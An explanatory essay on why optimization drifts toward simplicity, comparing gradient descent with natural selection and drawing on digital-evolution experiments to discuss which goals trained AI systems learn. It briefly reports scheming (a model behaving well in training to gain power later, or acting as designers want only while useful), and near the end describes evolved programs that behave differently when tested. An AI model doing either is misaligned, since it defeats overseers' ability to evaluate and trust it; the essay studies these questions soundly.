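# Why optimization tends toward simplicity, and what that means for learned goals

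## What do selection, efficiency and simplicity mean?

Optimization is a search among variants for the ones that score better on some measure. Natural selection searches among organisms this way. Training a neural network searches among settings of its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Biologists and computer scientists have both noticed that such searches often end in something simple, but the results look very different in the two fields. Self-copying molecules and programs that compete only on copying tend to lose nearly everything that copying does not require. Neural networks can end up with something more useful. For example, a network learning modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock) may first memorize its examples and much later start correctly answering sums it has never seen. Researchers call this late jump grokking,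 and *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) found that it coincides with a compression-like simplification inside the network.

One search leaves a stub and another finds a compact general rule. Whether these outcomes share a cause matters for AI safety, because developers make AI systems by optimization and need to know what goals the systems learn. If optimization favours simple things, it may also favour simple goals. But people who make this argument use "selection" and "simple" in different senses.

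### Selection with and without a population

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard conditions for natural selection: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts a single network, with no population or offspring. It tries to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network's answers are bad. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient, which gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. It then changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

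Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that both are cases of one broader process. That process needs only a system whose features vary, some states that last longer than others, and enough continuity that each state resembles the recent ones. Arthur illustrates this with a combination lock that has 23 lettered wheels. Spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take about 10^25 years to hit a given phrase. If each correct letter stays in place once found, the wait falls to about ten minutes, even though there is still only one lock. Gradient descent meets the same conditions, since a network far from a good solution changes quickly and one close to it barely changes. Selection in this broad sense is any process that keeps or strengthens variants that score better.

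There is also a mathematical link. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a scheme that nudges all the weights of a single network at random. The scheme always accepts the nudge if the loss falls, and accepts it only sometimes if the loss rises. They proved that for very small nudges the network moves, on average, exactly as it would under gradient descent. Blind mutation plus a test can therefore reproduce a directed update. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, goes further and writes natural selection and most training algorithms as one equation:

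change in parameters = M f + b + ξ

Here f is the slope of performance, M rescales the step, b covers effects such as momentum, and ξ is noise. In a population, M measures how much the traits vary, so a species with no variation in some direction cannot move that way, however much it would gain. Frank presents the equation as a way of dividing change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis, so we can't use it to determine whether evolution and training end up in similar places.

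There are good reasons to think they might not. A population holds many variants at once, so a rare short one can spread while the long ones are still around, whereas a network in training has only one setting of its weights at a time. Mutation is random and can delete half a genome at once, while a gradient step nudges a fixed list of numbers in a direction the algorithm has calculated to be downhill. The proof by Whitelam and colleagues covers only small nudges, and they note that it does not extend to schemes that mutate the structure of the network. Those schemes are the closest counterpart to a deletion. Arthur concedes that the variation in gradient descent is not random and compares it to selective breeding, where a breeder steers what comes next. The LessWrong post *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* favors the same comparison over the natural-selection analogy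 in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The difference between replicators and trained networks that matters most for the puzzle about simplicity is how they are scored. A replicator's score is the number of copies it leaves, and every extra symbol takes time or material to copy, so length automatically counts against it. A network is scored by a loss, which contains only what the designer put there. Unless the designer adds a penalty, the network gains nothing by leaving weights idle, and it has as many weights at the end of training as at the start.

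Efficiency pressure is an advantage for variants that use less of a resource, such as code length, time, memory or computation. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, separates two ways that simplicity could matter. A simpler goal might take up fewer parameters and free the rest for earning reward. This would be efficiency pressure acting indirectly, since simplicity would matter only because it raises reward. Alternatively, the training process might favour simple solutions over equally good complicated ones, as an extra criterion on top of reward, which would not be efficiency pressure.

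Selection by itself does not push towards simplicity. Arthur points out that selection favours whatever persists better, which is sometimes a shorter genome and sometimes greater complexity.

### Four things people call simple

People who say that optimization finds simple solutions may have any of these in mind:

- The code is short, as with a genome or program of few symbols.
- The function has a short description, whatever the length of the code that happens to compute it.
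- Each answer takes little computation at run time.
- Many different settings of the weights produce the same function, so that a random draw is likely to hit it.

Two programs can compute the same function and differ greatly in size. For example, the parity function on strings of twenty binary digits outputs 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. One program for it is a lookup table that lists the answer for each of the 1,048,576 possible strings. Another is a formula that adds up the digits and checks whether the total is odd.

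The table has 1,048,576 rows and the formula fits on one line, so by length of code the formula is far simpler. By computation the table is simpler, because a computer can use the string as an address and fetch the answer in one step, while the formula has to go through twenty digits. By the second sense of simplicity the two programs are equally simple, because they compute the same function, which has a short description even when it is stored as a million rows.

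The number of weight settings is the surprising one. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) drew random weights for the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and checked what the resulting networks computed. None of the ten million draws computed parity. The same test on LSTMs, an older architecture that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory, produced parity over 60,000 times as often as picking at random from all possible functions would. That makes some sense, because to compute parity, a running memory only has to flip each time a 1 comes in.

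Parity is difficult for a transformer because changing any one digit changes the answer. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proved that when a transformer computes a function this sensitive on long inputs, small changes to its weights usually give a different and less sensitive function. Transformers that compute parity do exist, but they are isolated. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) showed that a transformer with random weights almost surely fails at parity once the strings are long enough. The same result holds for functions that copy one particular digit, even though these have very short descriptions. Yet the paper also found that transformers reliably learn to copy the first digit at moderate lengths, so a function can be rare among random networks and still be learnable.

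Parity was chosen as an example because it is awkward. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes it as a long-standing hard case for gradient-based learning, and cites several papers which find that functions with short descriptions are generally abundant among weight settings. The second and fourth senses may therefore agree most of the time, but this is a finding only if "simple" means something other than "common". *Scheming AIs* raises this worry about goals. If someone defines a simple goal as one that takes up a lot of the space of possible goals, then calling a goal simple adds nothing to the observation that such goals are common.

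### Measuring the length of a description

The usual way to make the second sense exact is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given object and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the standard examples. A string of ten thousand 1s has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. So do the first ten thousand digits of π, which look random but come from a short program. A string of coin flips usually has no better program than one that contains the whole string and prints it. Most strings are like this, and fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. To apply the measure to a function, one can write its outputs for all possible inputs as a string. For twenty-digit parity, that string is over a million bits long, but a one-line program prints it.

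No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but researchers can get an upper limit by compressing an object with ordinary software and measuring the size of the compressed file. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) did this with neural networks and found that the limit rose while a network memorized and fell when it began to generalize. The limit can be far too high, though. For example, a standard compressor finds no pattern in the binary digits of π, even though a short program can generate them.

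Description length is a related measure, better suited to noisy data. It adds the bits needed to state a model to the bits needed to state the data given the model. The statistician Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978 that the best model is the one with the smallest total, and *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) reviews how the idea has developed since. Suppose we have 1,000 of the twenty-digit strings with their parities, and ten of the labels are wrong. Listing the labels takes 1,000 bits. If the formula takes 100 bits and identifying the ten errors takes about 80 more, the total is only about 180. With only 50 strings and no errors, the list takes 50 bits, while the formula still takes 100. A general rule gives the shorter description only when it covers enough cases.

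The fourth sense can also be measured in bits. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) build a code that gives a function a shorter codeword when a larger share of the weight space computes it to within some tolerance. A function that fills 1/1,024 of the space takes ten bits, and one that fills a millionth takes about twenty. A function with a short codeword in one architecture can have a long one in another, as parity does in transformers.

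### Simple in which language?

Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language. The shortest program that produces a given string may be longer in LISP than in Java, but the difference is limited. Someone can write a Java translator in LISP, which turns any Java program into a LISP program that is longer by at most the length of the translator. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) points out that this fixed difference may be large but stops mattering once the strings are long enough.

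The choice of language can matter a great deal for a single short object. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) notes that one can give a fixed string any complexity by constructing a suitable language, for instance one with a built-in command that prints the string. Grünwald and Vitányi likewise say that the theory supports meaningful claims about how complexity grows with length, but that the value for one object means little by itself.

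A goal can be described fairly briefly, so the choice of description language can change which of two goals counts as simpler. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) imagine an agent that learns to run mazes in which every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there, and the two goals are about equally short in English. In a language of pixel values, checking for red takes only three numbers, while identifying a door requires a long description of shapes. For a network that already has a good internal detector for doors, that gap might close or reverse. The relevant language is whatever the network has to build with at the time, so the length of a goal's English description doesn't show how simple the goal is for the network.

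### What counts as a learned goal

A learned goal is an outcome that a trained system pursues across varied situations, whether or not its designers intended it. One way to look for such a goal is to infer it from what the system does, and Hubinger and colleagues call a goal inferred this way the behavioural objective. In the maze case, we could put the agent among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, and see which it goes to.

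They distinguish this from the mesa-objective, the standard that a system uses internally when its own computation searches through possible actions or plans. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but doesn't search for anything; its designer did the searching. One can always say that a bottle cap has the goal of behaving like a bottle cap, but this predicts nothing beyond what a list of its behaviour would. Description length gives a rough test, by which attributing a goal is worthwhile when the goal, plus the exceptions to it, is shorter than the list of actions it explains.

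Behaviour is often consistent with several goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse heading for the cheese in a maze wants that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure. That seems too strong for cases like the red door, where two candidate goals would lead to different movements and an experimenter can check, but it is a fair warning that behaviour limits how precisely one can specify a goal. Failure is also ambiguous, because a system may pursue a goal it lacks the ability to reach. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes common measures for mixing up the two. And a system with a different goal may act as its designers want for as long as that is useful to it.

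Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried both approaches on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model had to move through a text grid to a goal square. In one version, the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. This behaviour alone could suggest a weak preference for keys, or a habit acquired from the many games and puzzles where keys are useful. The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, and recovered a coarse map of the positions of the agent and the goal square. This shows that the model keeps track of where the goal is, but it is weaker evidence of a goal inside the model, because the prompt had told it which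 square to reach.

The shrunken replicator and the arithmetic network suggest different answers about what kind of goals optimization will produce. In the replicator's case, optimization keeps what the score requires and discards the rest. Training that worked this way would tend to produce degenerate strategies, which earn the score with little or none of the work that the designers wanted to measure, and shortcuts like "reach something red", which work on the training data but fail when conditions change. The arithmetic network suggests that a preference for short descriptions would produce general rules, because a rule that covers a thousand cases is shorter than a list of them. The same preference might also produce compact goals that hold up in new situations. Both answers could be right in different settings. A replicator rewarded only for copying has very little to generalize about,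 while there may be no simple shortcut that works across a large and varied set of training tasks.

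## Why do self-copying molecules and programs shrink?

The best-known shrinking replicator is the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. RNA is a chain of four kinds of building block called nucleotides, and Qβ uses it as its genome. Inside a bacterium, this RNA carries the instructions for the virus's protein coat and for part of the replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, put the RNA in a test tube with purified replicase and loose nucleotides. There, the RNA no longer had to produce a coat or an enzyme and only had to keep the sequences by which the replicase recognizes it.

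### Spiegelman's experiment

The first tube stood at 35 °C for 20 minutes. The researchers then moved about a twelfth of the liquid into a fresh tube with new enzyme and nucleotides, and made 74 such transfers in all. Strands that had produced more finished copies by each transfer made up more of the next tube's starting stock. To keep favouring the fastest strands, the researchers cut the time between transfers in stages, down to five minutes. They expected strands that had lost unneeded stretches to take over, because shorter strands take less time to copy.

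The RNA shrank in steps. After the fourth transfer, the tubes stopped producing RNA that could infect bacteria. By the ninth, the full-length strand had disappeared. By the 74th, the strands had lost 83% of the original genome, and new ones formed 15 times as fast as at the start. The shorter length explains only about a sixfold increase, since a strand 17% as long should take 17% of the time to copy. The rest came from the enzyme, which made RNA 2.6 times as fast when it worked on the short strands. Mills and colleagues took this as a sign that the strands had also become better at engaging the enzyme.

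The shrinking could not go on forever, because the replicase can complete copies of only some fragments of Qβ RNA. The survivors of such an experiment are close to minimal replicators, the shortest molecules that can still be copied in a given environment. As *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out, the RNA does not really copy itself, since the replicase copies it. The strands could become so short because the researchers supplied this enzyme, the most complicated part of the copying machinery, as part of the environment.

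Popular accounts report a more dramatic, twentyfold cut, from 4,500 nucleotides to 218 in 74 generations. *Origins of Life* (2017) repeats these lengths, and *Viruses and Evolution* starts from 4,217 nucleotides but also ends at 218. The 1967 paper doesn't support the figure of 218. It estimates the final strand's molecular weight at about 170,000 daltons, which corresponds to roughly 500 nucleotides. Levisohn and Spiegelman's *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules* (1969) gives a final length of 550 nucleotides, down from 3,600, a cut of about six and a half times. The US National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969* gives 3,300 and 470, a sevenfold cut. Even from a starting length of 4,217, a final length of 550 would be less than an eightfold cut.

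The 218 figure seems to belong to a different molecule. Sumper and Luce (1975), in *Evidence for De Novo Production of Self-Replicating and Environmentally Adapted RNA Structures*, studied the strands that replicase produces when no RNA is added to start it off. They mention that Mills and others had recently sequenced one such strand, which had 218 nucleotides. The popular story probably combines the number of transfers in one experiment with the length of a molecule from another. Each of the 74 transfers also covered several generations, because the RNA had to double three or four times per tube to make up for a twelvefold dilution. That comes to about 270 doublings in all.

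After RNA strands had lost their useless stretches, selection could still improve them without making them much shorter. Levisohn and Spiegelman ran further transfers in which one of the four nucleotides was scarce. A variant selected under the shortage doubled in 1.16 minutes, compared with 1.81 minutes for one selected with plentiful supplies. The new variant had almost the same length and composition, so it had not adapted by getting shorter or using less of the scarce nucleotide. Another variant became resistant to a chemical that slows copying, and the researchers again reported very little change in length.

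### Tierra

It is hard to see in a test tube what each variant does differently. With computer programs, one can read the code. The ecologist Thomas Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. All of them descend from one program of 80 instructions, which Ray wrote by hand and called the ancestor. It copies itself as follows:

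1. It searches memory for the marks at its own beginning and end. Each mark is a pattern of four idle instructions, which come in two kinds and work like 0s and 1s.
2. It subtracts one address from the other to get its size.
3. It reserves a free block of memory of that size.
4. It calls its copying routine, a loop that copies one instruction at a time into the new block.
5. It splits off the new program, which gets a processor of its own, and returns to step 3.

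Three other parts of the system turn this copying into evolution. The slicer gives each program a short turn to run. Once memory is about 80% full, the reaper deletes programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and programs that make errors move up faster. Mutation flips bits at random, occasionally anywhere in memory and more often during copying.

A flipped bit changes an instruction without adding or removing one, so programs change length only when a mutation makes them measure themselves wrongly. Ray describes one case in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. The ancestor's end mark is 1110, and the mark at the start of its copying routine is 1100. Flipping one bit turns 1100 into 1110. A program with this mutation treats the start of its copying routine as its own end, calculates its size as 45, and passes on only its first 45 instructions.

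The offspring has no copying routine, so it cannot reproduce on its own. But Tierra lets programs run each other's code, even though it stops them from writing in each other's memory. When the 45-instruction program searches for the mark 1100, it finds the one in a nearby 80-instruction program and runs the copying routine there. Ray calls it a parasite. It has fewer instructions to copy than its host, so it spreads quickly while hosts are plentiful. When hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copying routine within reach. They make errors and die, and the hosts recover.

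The parasite, like the RNA, could lose its copying machinery because the environment supplied it. In Tierra, though, the environment consists mostly of other programs, which also evolve. Some hosts evolved code that captured a parasite's processor and made it copy the host instead, which drove the parasites to extinction. Programs of 61 instructions then took over. They had shortened their marks from four idle instructions to three, and they could reproduce only next to similar programs, because each relied on a jump through its neighbour's code. Ray calls these programs social and suggests that selection favoured the arrangement because it made smaller programs possible. Programs of 27 instructions, which Ray calls cheaters, later invaded these groups. They sat between two neighbours and captured the processor as it passed from one to the other.

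People often cite a 22-instruction program as Tierra's smallest replicator, and Ray's paper confirms this and lists the code. Unlike the parasites, this program copies itself without help. It needs 146 steps to make its first copy, while the ancestor needs 839, so it is 5.75 times as efficient. As with the RNA, length explains only part of the gain. The program is 3.6 times shorter, and it also uses fewer steps per instruction copied, about 6.6 compared with the ancestor's 10.5. Other runs, which differed only in their random numbers, stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions, so selection for small size doesn't always find the smallest program.

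### When does it pay to be small?

Ray could choose how the length of a program's turn depends on its size. This makes it possible to work out when small programs should win. Suppose a program has s instructions and its turn lasts a × s^p steps, where Ray sets the power p and a is a constant. If the program takes c steps to copy each instruction, a full copy takes c × s steps. The number of copies it makes per turn is then:

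a s^p / (c s) = (a/c) s^(p−1)

When p is below 1, the exponent p − 1 is negative, so smaller programs reproduce faster. When p is 1, size doesn't affect how fast programs reproduce. When p is above 1, larger programs reproduce faster.

If two programs of sizes 80 and 40 both use ten steps per instruction, a copy takes 800 steps for the larger and 400 for the smaller. In this example, the smaller program gets 40 steps per turn whatever the value of p, so it always needs ten turns. If p is 0, the larger program also gets 40 steps per turn and needs twenty turns. If p is 1, it gets 80 steps and needs ten turns, and if p is 2, it gets 160 steps and needs five. These differences compound. With p at 0 and no deaths, one small program would become 1,024 after a hundred turns, while one large program would become 32.

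Length can also make copies less accurate. If each copied symbol has a probability R of going wrong, a program of length s produces a perfect copy with probability (1 − R)^s. With an error rate of 0.75%, that is about 74% for the 40-instruction program and 55% for the 80-instruction one. This second disadvantage applies only when the extra instructions do something, because an error in idle code does no harm.

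When Ray changed the rule by setting p to favour large programs, sizes usually rose gradually to a plateau in the upper hundreds, and in one run they passed 23,000. So the shrinking in Tierra came from the way the system penalized length, not from self-copying alone.

In the runs with p at 1, program lengths stayed in the eighties for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within one or two million instructions, programs with lengths of about 400 to 800 replaced them. Ray never saw these populations return to small sizes or grow much larger. The formula can't account for this jump because it predicts no advantage for either size. It leaves out deaths, mutation and the ways programs use each other's code, any of which might have favoured the longer programs.

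The formula also contains c, the number of steps per copied instruction, and longer code sometimes makes c smaller. In the ancestor's copying loop, each pass copies one instruction, updates some counters, checks whether the job is finished, and jumps back to the start. After a run of fifteen billion instructions, Ray found a program whose loop copied three instructions per pass, so it needed only one check and one jump for every three instructions. This technique, which programmers also use and call unrolling the loop, reduced c from ten to six.

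The step count would have been five, but a second adaptation offset some of the gain. The program was 36 instructions long but reserved a block of memory for 72. In that run, the length of a turn depended on the size of the block, so the program got twice its share of processor time. This strategy was degenerate because the program got the extra time meant for longer programs without being any longer.

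The 22-instruction replicator also uses a plain loop that takes six steps per instruction. Ignoring the memory-block trick, we can compare it with the 36-instruction unrolled program, which takes five. For a full copy, the short program's loop needs 22 × 6 = 132 steps, and the unrolled one needs 36 × 5 = 180. The short program therefore copies itself faster if all turns are equally long. If turns are proportional to program size, only the number of steps per instruction matters, and the longer program is faster. Efficiency pressure can therefore favour longer code when extra length carries little penalty and extra steps carry a large one.

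### The shortest possible replicators

Avida is a later system like Tierra, with a language of 26 instructions. In *Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution*, Ofria, Adami and Collier used it to isolate the effect that Spiegelman's group had seen. They took programs that had evolved in a complex environment and moved them to one where only copying mattered. The programs lost the code that had become useless, so they became shorter and copied themselves faster. Ofria and colleagues call this pressure compression selection. It comes from the time needed to copy each symbol, and they expect it to be weak where that time is short.

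Avida's language is small enough that researchers could find the minimum length of a self-replicating program, which is eight instructions. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested all of the roughly eight billion possible programs of seven instructions and found that none could replicate. Earlier searches had ruled out lengths five and six. Of the roughly 209 billion programs of eight instructions, 914 could replicate, or about one in 230 million. All 914 contain the three instructions that reserve memory, copy a symbol and split off the offspring.

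Self-replicators can be rarer among short programs than among longer ones. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, generated a billion random programs at each of three lengths and found 6 replicators of length 8, 58 of length 15 and 106 of length 30. None of the replicators of length 15 or 30 copied itself exactly, even with mutation switched off, and most produced shorter offspring. Some shrinking can therefore come from faulty copying, before selection acts. The six replicators of length 8 did copy themselves exactly, probably because nothing shorter works.

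Programs of the same length can also differ in how well they tolerate change. *Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map...* (C G and Adami, 2021) extended the search to all 5.43 trillion programs of nine instructions and found 36,171 replicators. Each replicator has 225 variants that differ from it by one instruction. For the most robust replicator, 74 of these could still replicate, but for the most fragile, none could, so evolution could not improve the fragile one by changing one instruction at a time.

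The 914 shortest replicators fall into two families that copy themselves in different ways, and no single change turns a member of one family into a member of the other. C G and colleagues evolved ten populations from each replicator in an environment that also rewarded simple logical calculations with extra processor time. Nearly all the replicators became fitter. In one family, the programs grew longer and evolved the ability to do some of the calculations. In the other, they grew less and rarely or never evolved that ability.

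The researchers then put ten copies of each of the 914 programs into a single population and repeated the contest 200 times. Three programs won 131 of the contests. They were the fastest copiers at the start and came from the family that could grow. C G and colleagues caution that copying fast and being able to grow need not go together. If the fastest copier had belonged to the other family, it could have taken over and then limited how complex its descendants could become.

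## When does selection favour more complex programs?

Avida programs can also grow if the benefits of longer code outweigh the extra time needed to copy it. After showing that programs shrink when only copying matters, Ofria and colleagues started new populations from a simple self-copying program of 20 instructions and let them evolve in three worlds. The first rewarded only copying, the second gave extra processor time to programs that performed any of 10 logical operations on numbers, and the third rewarded 78 operations. The researchers ran the experiment 100 times in each world, with populations of up to 3,600 programs. Programs grew longer in worlds that rewarded more operations. The longer programs took more time to copy themselves, but the extra processor time more than made up for the delay.

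In all three worlds, the researchers cancelled the length penalty by giving each program processor time in proportion to its length. The shrinking runs kept the penalty and started from programs that had evolved in a complex world. The shrinking and growing runs therefore differ in their rewards, penalty and starting program, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of rewards. The three new worlds differ only in their rewards, so they give cleaner evidence that rewards lengthen programs. But no run combined rewards with a length penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how large a reward must be to outweigh one.

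### What a longer genome has to earn

Ofria and colleagues describe two pressures besides compression selection, which favours shorter genomes. Transmission selection favours information that helps a program reproduce faster, such as the code for a rewarded operation, and storing this information usually takes more instructions. Neutrality selection favours genomes in which a larger share of mutations do no harm. To isolate neutrality selection, they fixed all genomes at 100 instructions and compared three mutation rates. Populations with higher rates evolved genomes that tolerated a larger share of mutations. In every population, though, this share slowly fell because previously idle instructions became part of useful code.

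Mutation makes length costly even when processor time does not. Ofria and colleagues adjust the earlier formula for perfect copies, (1 − R)^s, to allow for harmless errors. The probability that a program's offspring works as well as its parent is then:

F = (1 − R + νR)^ℓ

Here R is again the error rate per instruction, ν is the share of errors that do no harm, and ℓ is the number of instructions.

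In the growth runs, R was 0.75%. If every error is harmful, ν is 0, and a genome of 20 instructions produces intact offspring about 86% of the time (0.9925^20), compared with about 47% for a genome of 100 instructions. The long program therefore has to reproduce about 1.8 times as fast as the short one to leave as many intact offspring. If the length penalty applies, the long program also takes five times as long to copy, assuming the same number of steps per instruction, so it needs about nine times as much processor time to match the short one.

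If 80 of the 100 instructions are idle, ν is 0.8 and F returns to 86%, the same as for the short program, although the idle code still takes time to copy.

Gupta, LaBar and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of genome size in asexual populations*, tested how mutation affects genome length by evolving Avida programs at six error rates, from 0.25% to 10% per instruction. A genome with 100 working instructions would be copied without error about 78% of the time at the lowest rate, but only about once in 38,000 attempts at the highest. As expected from the formula, populations with higher error rates evolved shorter genomes (the correlation was −0.72, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). When the researchers swapped the highest and lowest rates halfway through some runs, the long genomes began to shrink and the short ones began to grow.

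At the lowest error rate, new abilities often followed an increase in length. Gupta and colleagues traced the ancestors of the fittest programs and found that when a new ability appeared, an insertion had occurred within the previous 20 ancestors in 87% of cases, and a deletion in 60%. They infer that programs often grow in two steps, first gaining extra code and then acquiring mutations that give it a function. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (Adami, Ofria and Collier, 2000) compares such added length to blank tape, which holds no information until selection writes on it.

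Adami and colleagues also showed that a genome can become more complex without growing. They defined complexity as the amount of information a genome holds about its environment, and estimated it by testing which instructions could change without harm. The less an instruction can vary without harm, the more information it carries. In one run with genomes fixed at 100 instructions, a single evolutionary advance raised the estimate from 49.4 to 55.0, which is about the information carried by six instructions that cannot change at all. This kind of complexity depends on the environment, and they note that simple environments produce only simple genomes.

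### Building complex functions from simpler ones

A large reward does little if no short series of changes leads to it. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) studied how Avida programs evolve a function called EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The language's only logical instruction is "nand", which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. A program has to use nand at least five times to compute EQU, and the shortest program the researchers could write to do this has 19 instructions, not counting any code for copying itself.

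The starting program had 50 instructions: 15 for copying itself and 35 that were filler. In the main experiment, programs received extra processor time for performing EQU or any of eight simpler functions. The simplest doubled a program's processor time, EQU multiplied it by 32, and rewards for different functions were multiplied together. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, even though more distinct programs appeared in these populations.

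No particular simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve. The researchers ran 360 more populations in which they withdrew the rewards for one or two simpler functions, and 34% of them still evolved EQU. But EQU always built on earlier functions. In one population they examined closely, the first program with EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed EQU. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions the program could perform.

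In the same population, the mutation just before EQU appeared was harmful: it disabled one of the simplest functions and cut reproduction by more than half. Yet reversing that mutation in the first program that could perform EQU removed the ability. The harmful mutation had survived for one step, and the next mutation made it useful.

Here too, programs received processor time in proportion to their length, which removed the basic length penalty. The programs that first performed EQU had between 49 and 356 instructions, and most were longer than the starting program. The reward for EQU alone would have been enough to offset the ninefold disadvantage in the example above, but Lenski and colleagues did not run the experiment with the length penalty.

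Other programs can also make complexity worthwhile, as the parasites did in Tierra. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg, 2021) studied Stringmol, a simulated chemistry whose molecules are strings of code that copy one another. Short parasites soon appeared and spread because they took less time to copy. The replicators then evolved to copy more slowly, which reduced the parasites' advantage, and to tell their own kind from parasites in increasingly complex ways.

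### Compact copying code leaves room for other work

Avida and Tierra begin with a program that a person wrote to copy itself. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, began with 524,288 programs of random bytes instead, so both copying and useful calculation had to evolve. Every program is exactly 32 bytes long and uses the machine code of the Z80, an early microprocessor. The population is divided into 32 regions, and each region has its own polynomial to compute, such as 2n or n² + n. Each round works as follows:

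1. Each program has a 1 in 64 chance that one of its bytes changes at random.
2. The system pairs up programs, usually with a neighbour but 5% of the time with a program from anywhere in the population.
3. It tests the first program of each pair on three inputs between 0 and 15. The program passes only if it gets all three right.
4. A program that passes is more likely to interact with its partner. If they interact, the system joins the two into one 64-byte memory and runs the code from the start of the first program.
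5. It splits the memory back into two 32-byte programs, which replace the original pair.

A program spreads only if its own code overwrites its partner during step 4, because the system never copies programs for them. Passing the test gives a program more chances to do this, but one that passes and cannot copy itself soon disappears.

The first successful replicators copied two bytes at a time, using a long chain of paired instructions that filled all 32 bytes. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell, because these replicators had no room for other code and overwrote programs that could do the calculations. Later, replicators based on a single block-copy instruction took over. They needed only a few bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks rose again as task code evolved in the remaining bytes.

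One advantage of the compact replicators was that they tolerated mutations better. In the version that Cicala and colleagues tested, only four of the 32 bytes did the copying, so a random change would miss them seven times out of eight. The compact replicators did not have fewer bytes to copy, because all programs have the same length. This looks like neutrality selection. It did not require tasks, since the compact replicators still took over, though more slowly, when the researchers removed the tests.

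The tasks mattered more when the researchers disabled the block-copy instruction and its close relatives, leaving only one that copies a single byte. A program needs a loop to use that instruction, and the test version took 11 bytes. These looping replicators still consistently displaced the ones that filled all 32 bytes when there were tasks, but without tasks the displacement was incomplete after ten million rounds. The comparison is imperfect because removing the tests also let every program interact at the full rate. Still, it suggests that selection for doing more can speed up the shrinking of the copying code.

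Cicala and colleagues also penalized programs for taking many steps in the test. The chance that a selected program interacts is:

p = 1 − C × k/512 if it passes the test, and p = 0.3 if it fails

Here k is the average number of steps the program takes, 512 is the maximum allowed, and C sets the strength of the penalty. With C at 0.3, a passing program that stops after 15 steps has about a 99% chance of interacting, while one that never stops has a 70% chance. With C at 0.7, a program that never stops has a 30% chance, so it gains nothing from passing.

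The researchers tried eight values of C from 0 to 0.7, with 100 runs each. Programs took fewer steps under stronger penalties (correlation −0.61 across the 800 runs), mainly because they evolved to halt once they had the answer. The penalty did not change how often programs solved the tasks overall.

In a minority of runs, programs evolved to halt only when the system was testing them. During a test, one of the processor's memory slots holds the input, which is nonzero 15 times out of 16. When two programs interact, the same slot always holds zero. Some programs evolved a branch that checks this slot and halts only if the value is nonzero. This behaviour was more common under stronger penalties, but the correlation was only 0.21.

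Some programs also used the slot to avoid running their copying code during tests, which saved 32 to 46 steps. In one program for n², the processor reads the copy instruction as part of a different instruction during a test, so the program copies nothing. When the program meets a partner, a jump makes the processor start reading at a different byte, and the copy instruction works. This program takes about 26 steps on average, compared with 55 for an evolved program that solves the easier task 2n but copies itself during every test.

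The penalty therefore reduced computation but made some of the code more intricate. Those programs still solved their tasks correctly, so they weren't cheating on the test. But the penalty applied only during tests, which favoured programs that behaved differently when tested.

As in Lenski's experiment, harder tasks depended on easier ones. When programs never interacted across regions, they solved only linear tasks. Giving the whole population a single task didn't help much, and neither did partial credit for nearly correct answers. With occasional mixing, a solution to one polynomial could enter another region and become the starting point for solving a harder one.

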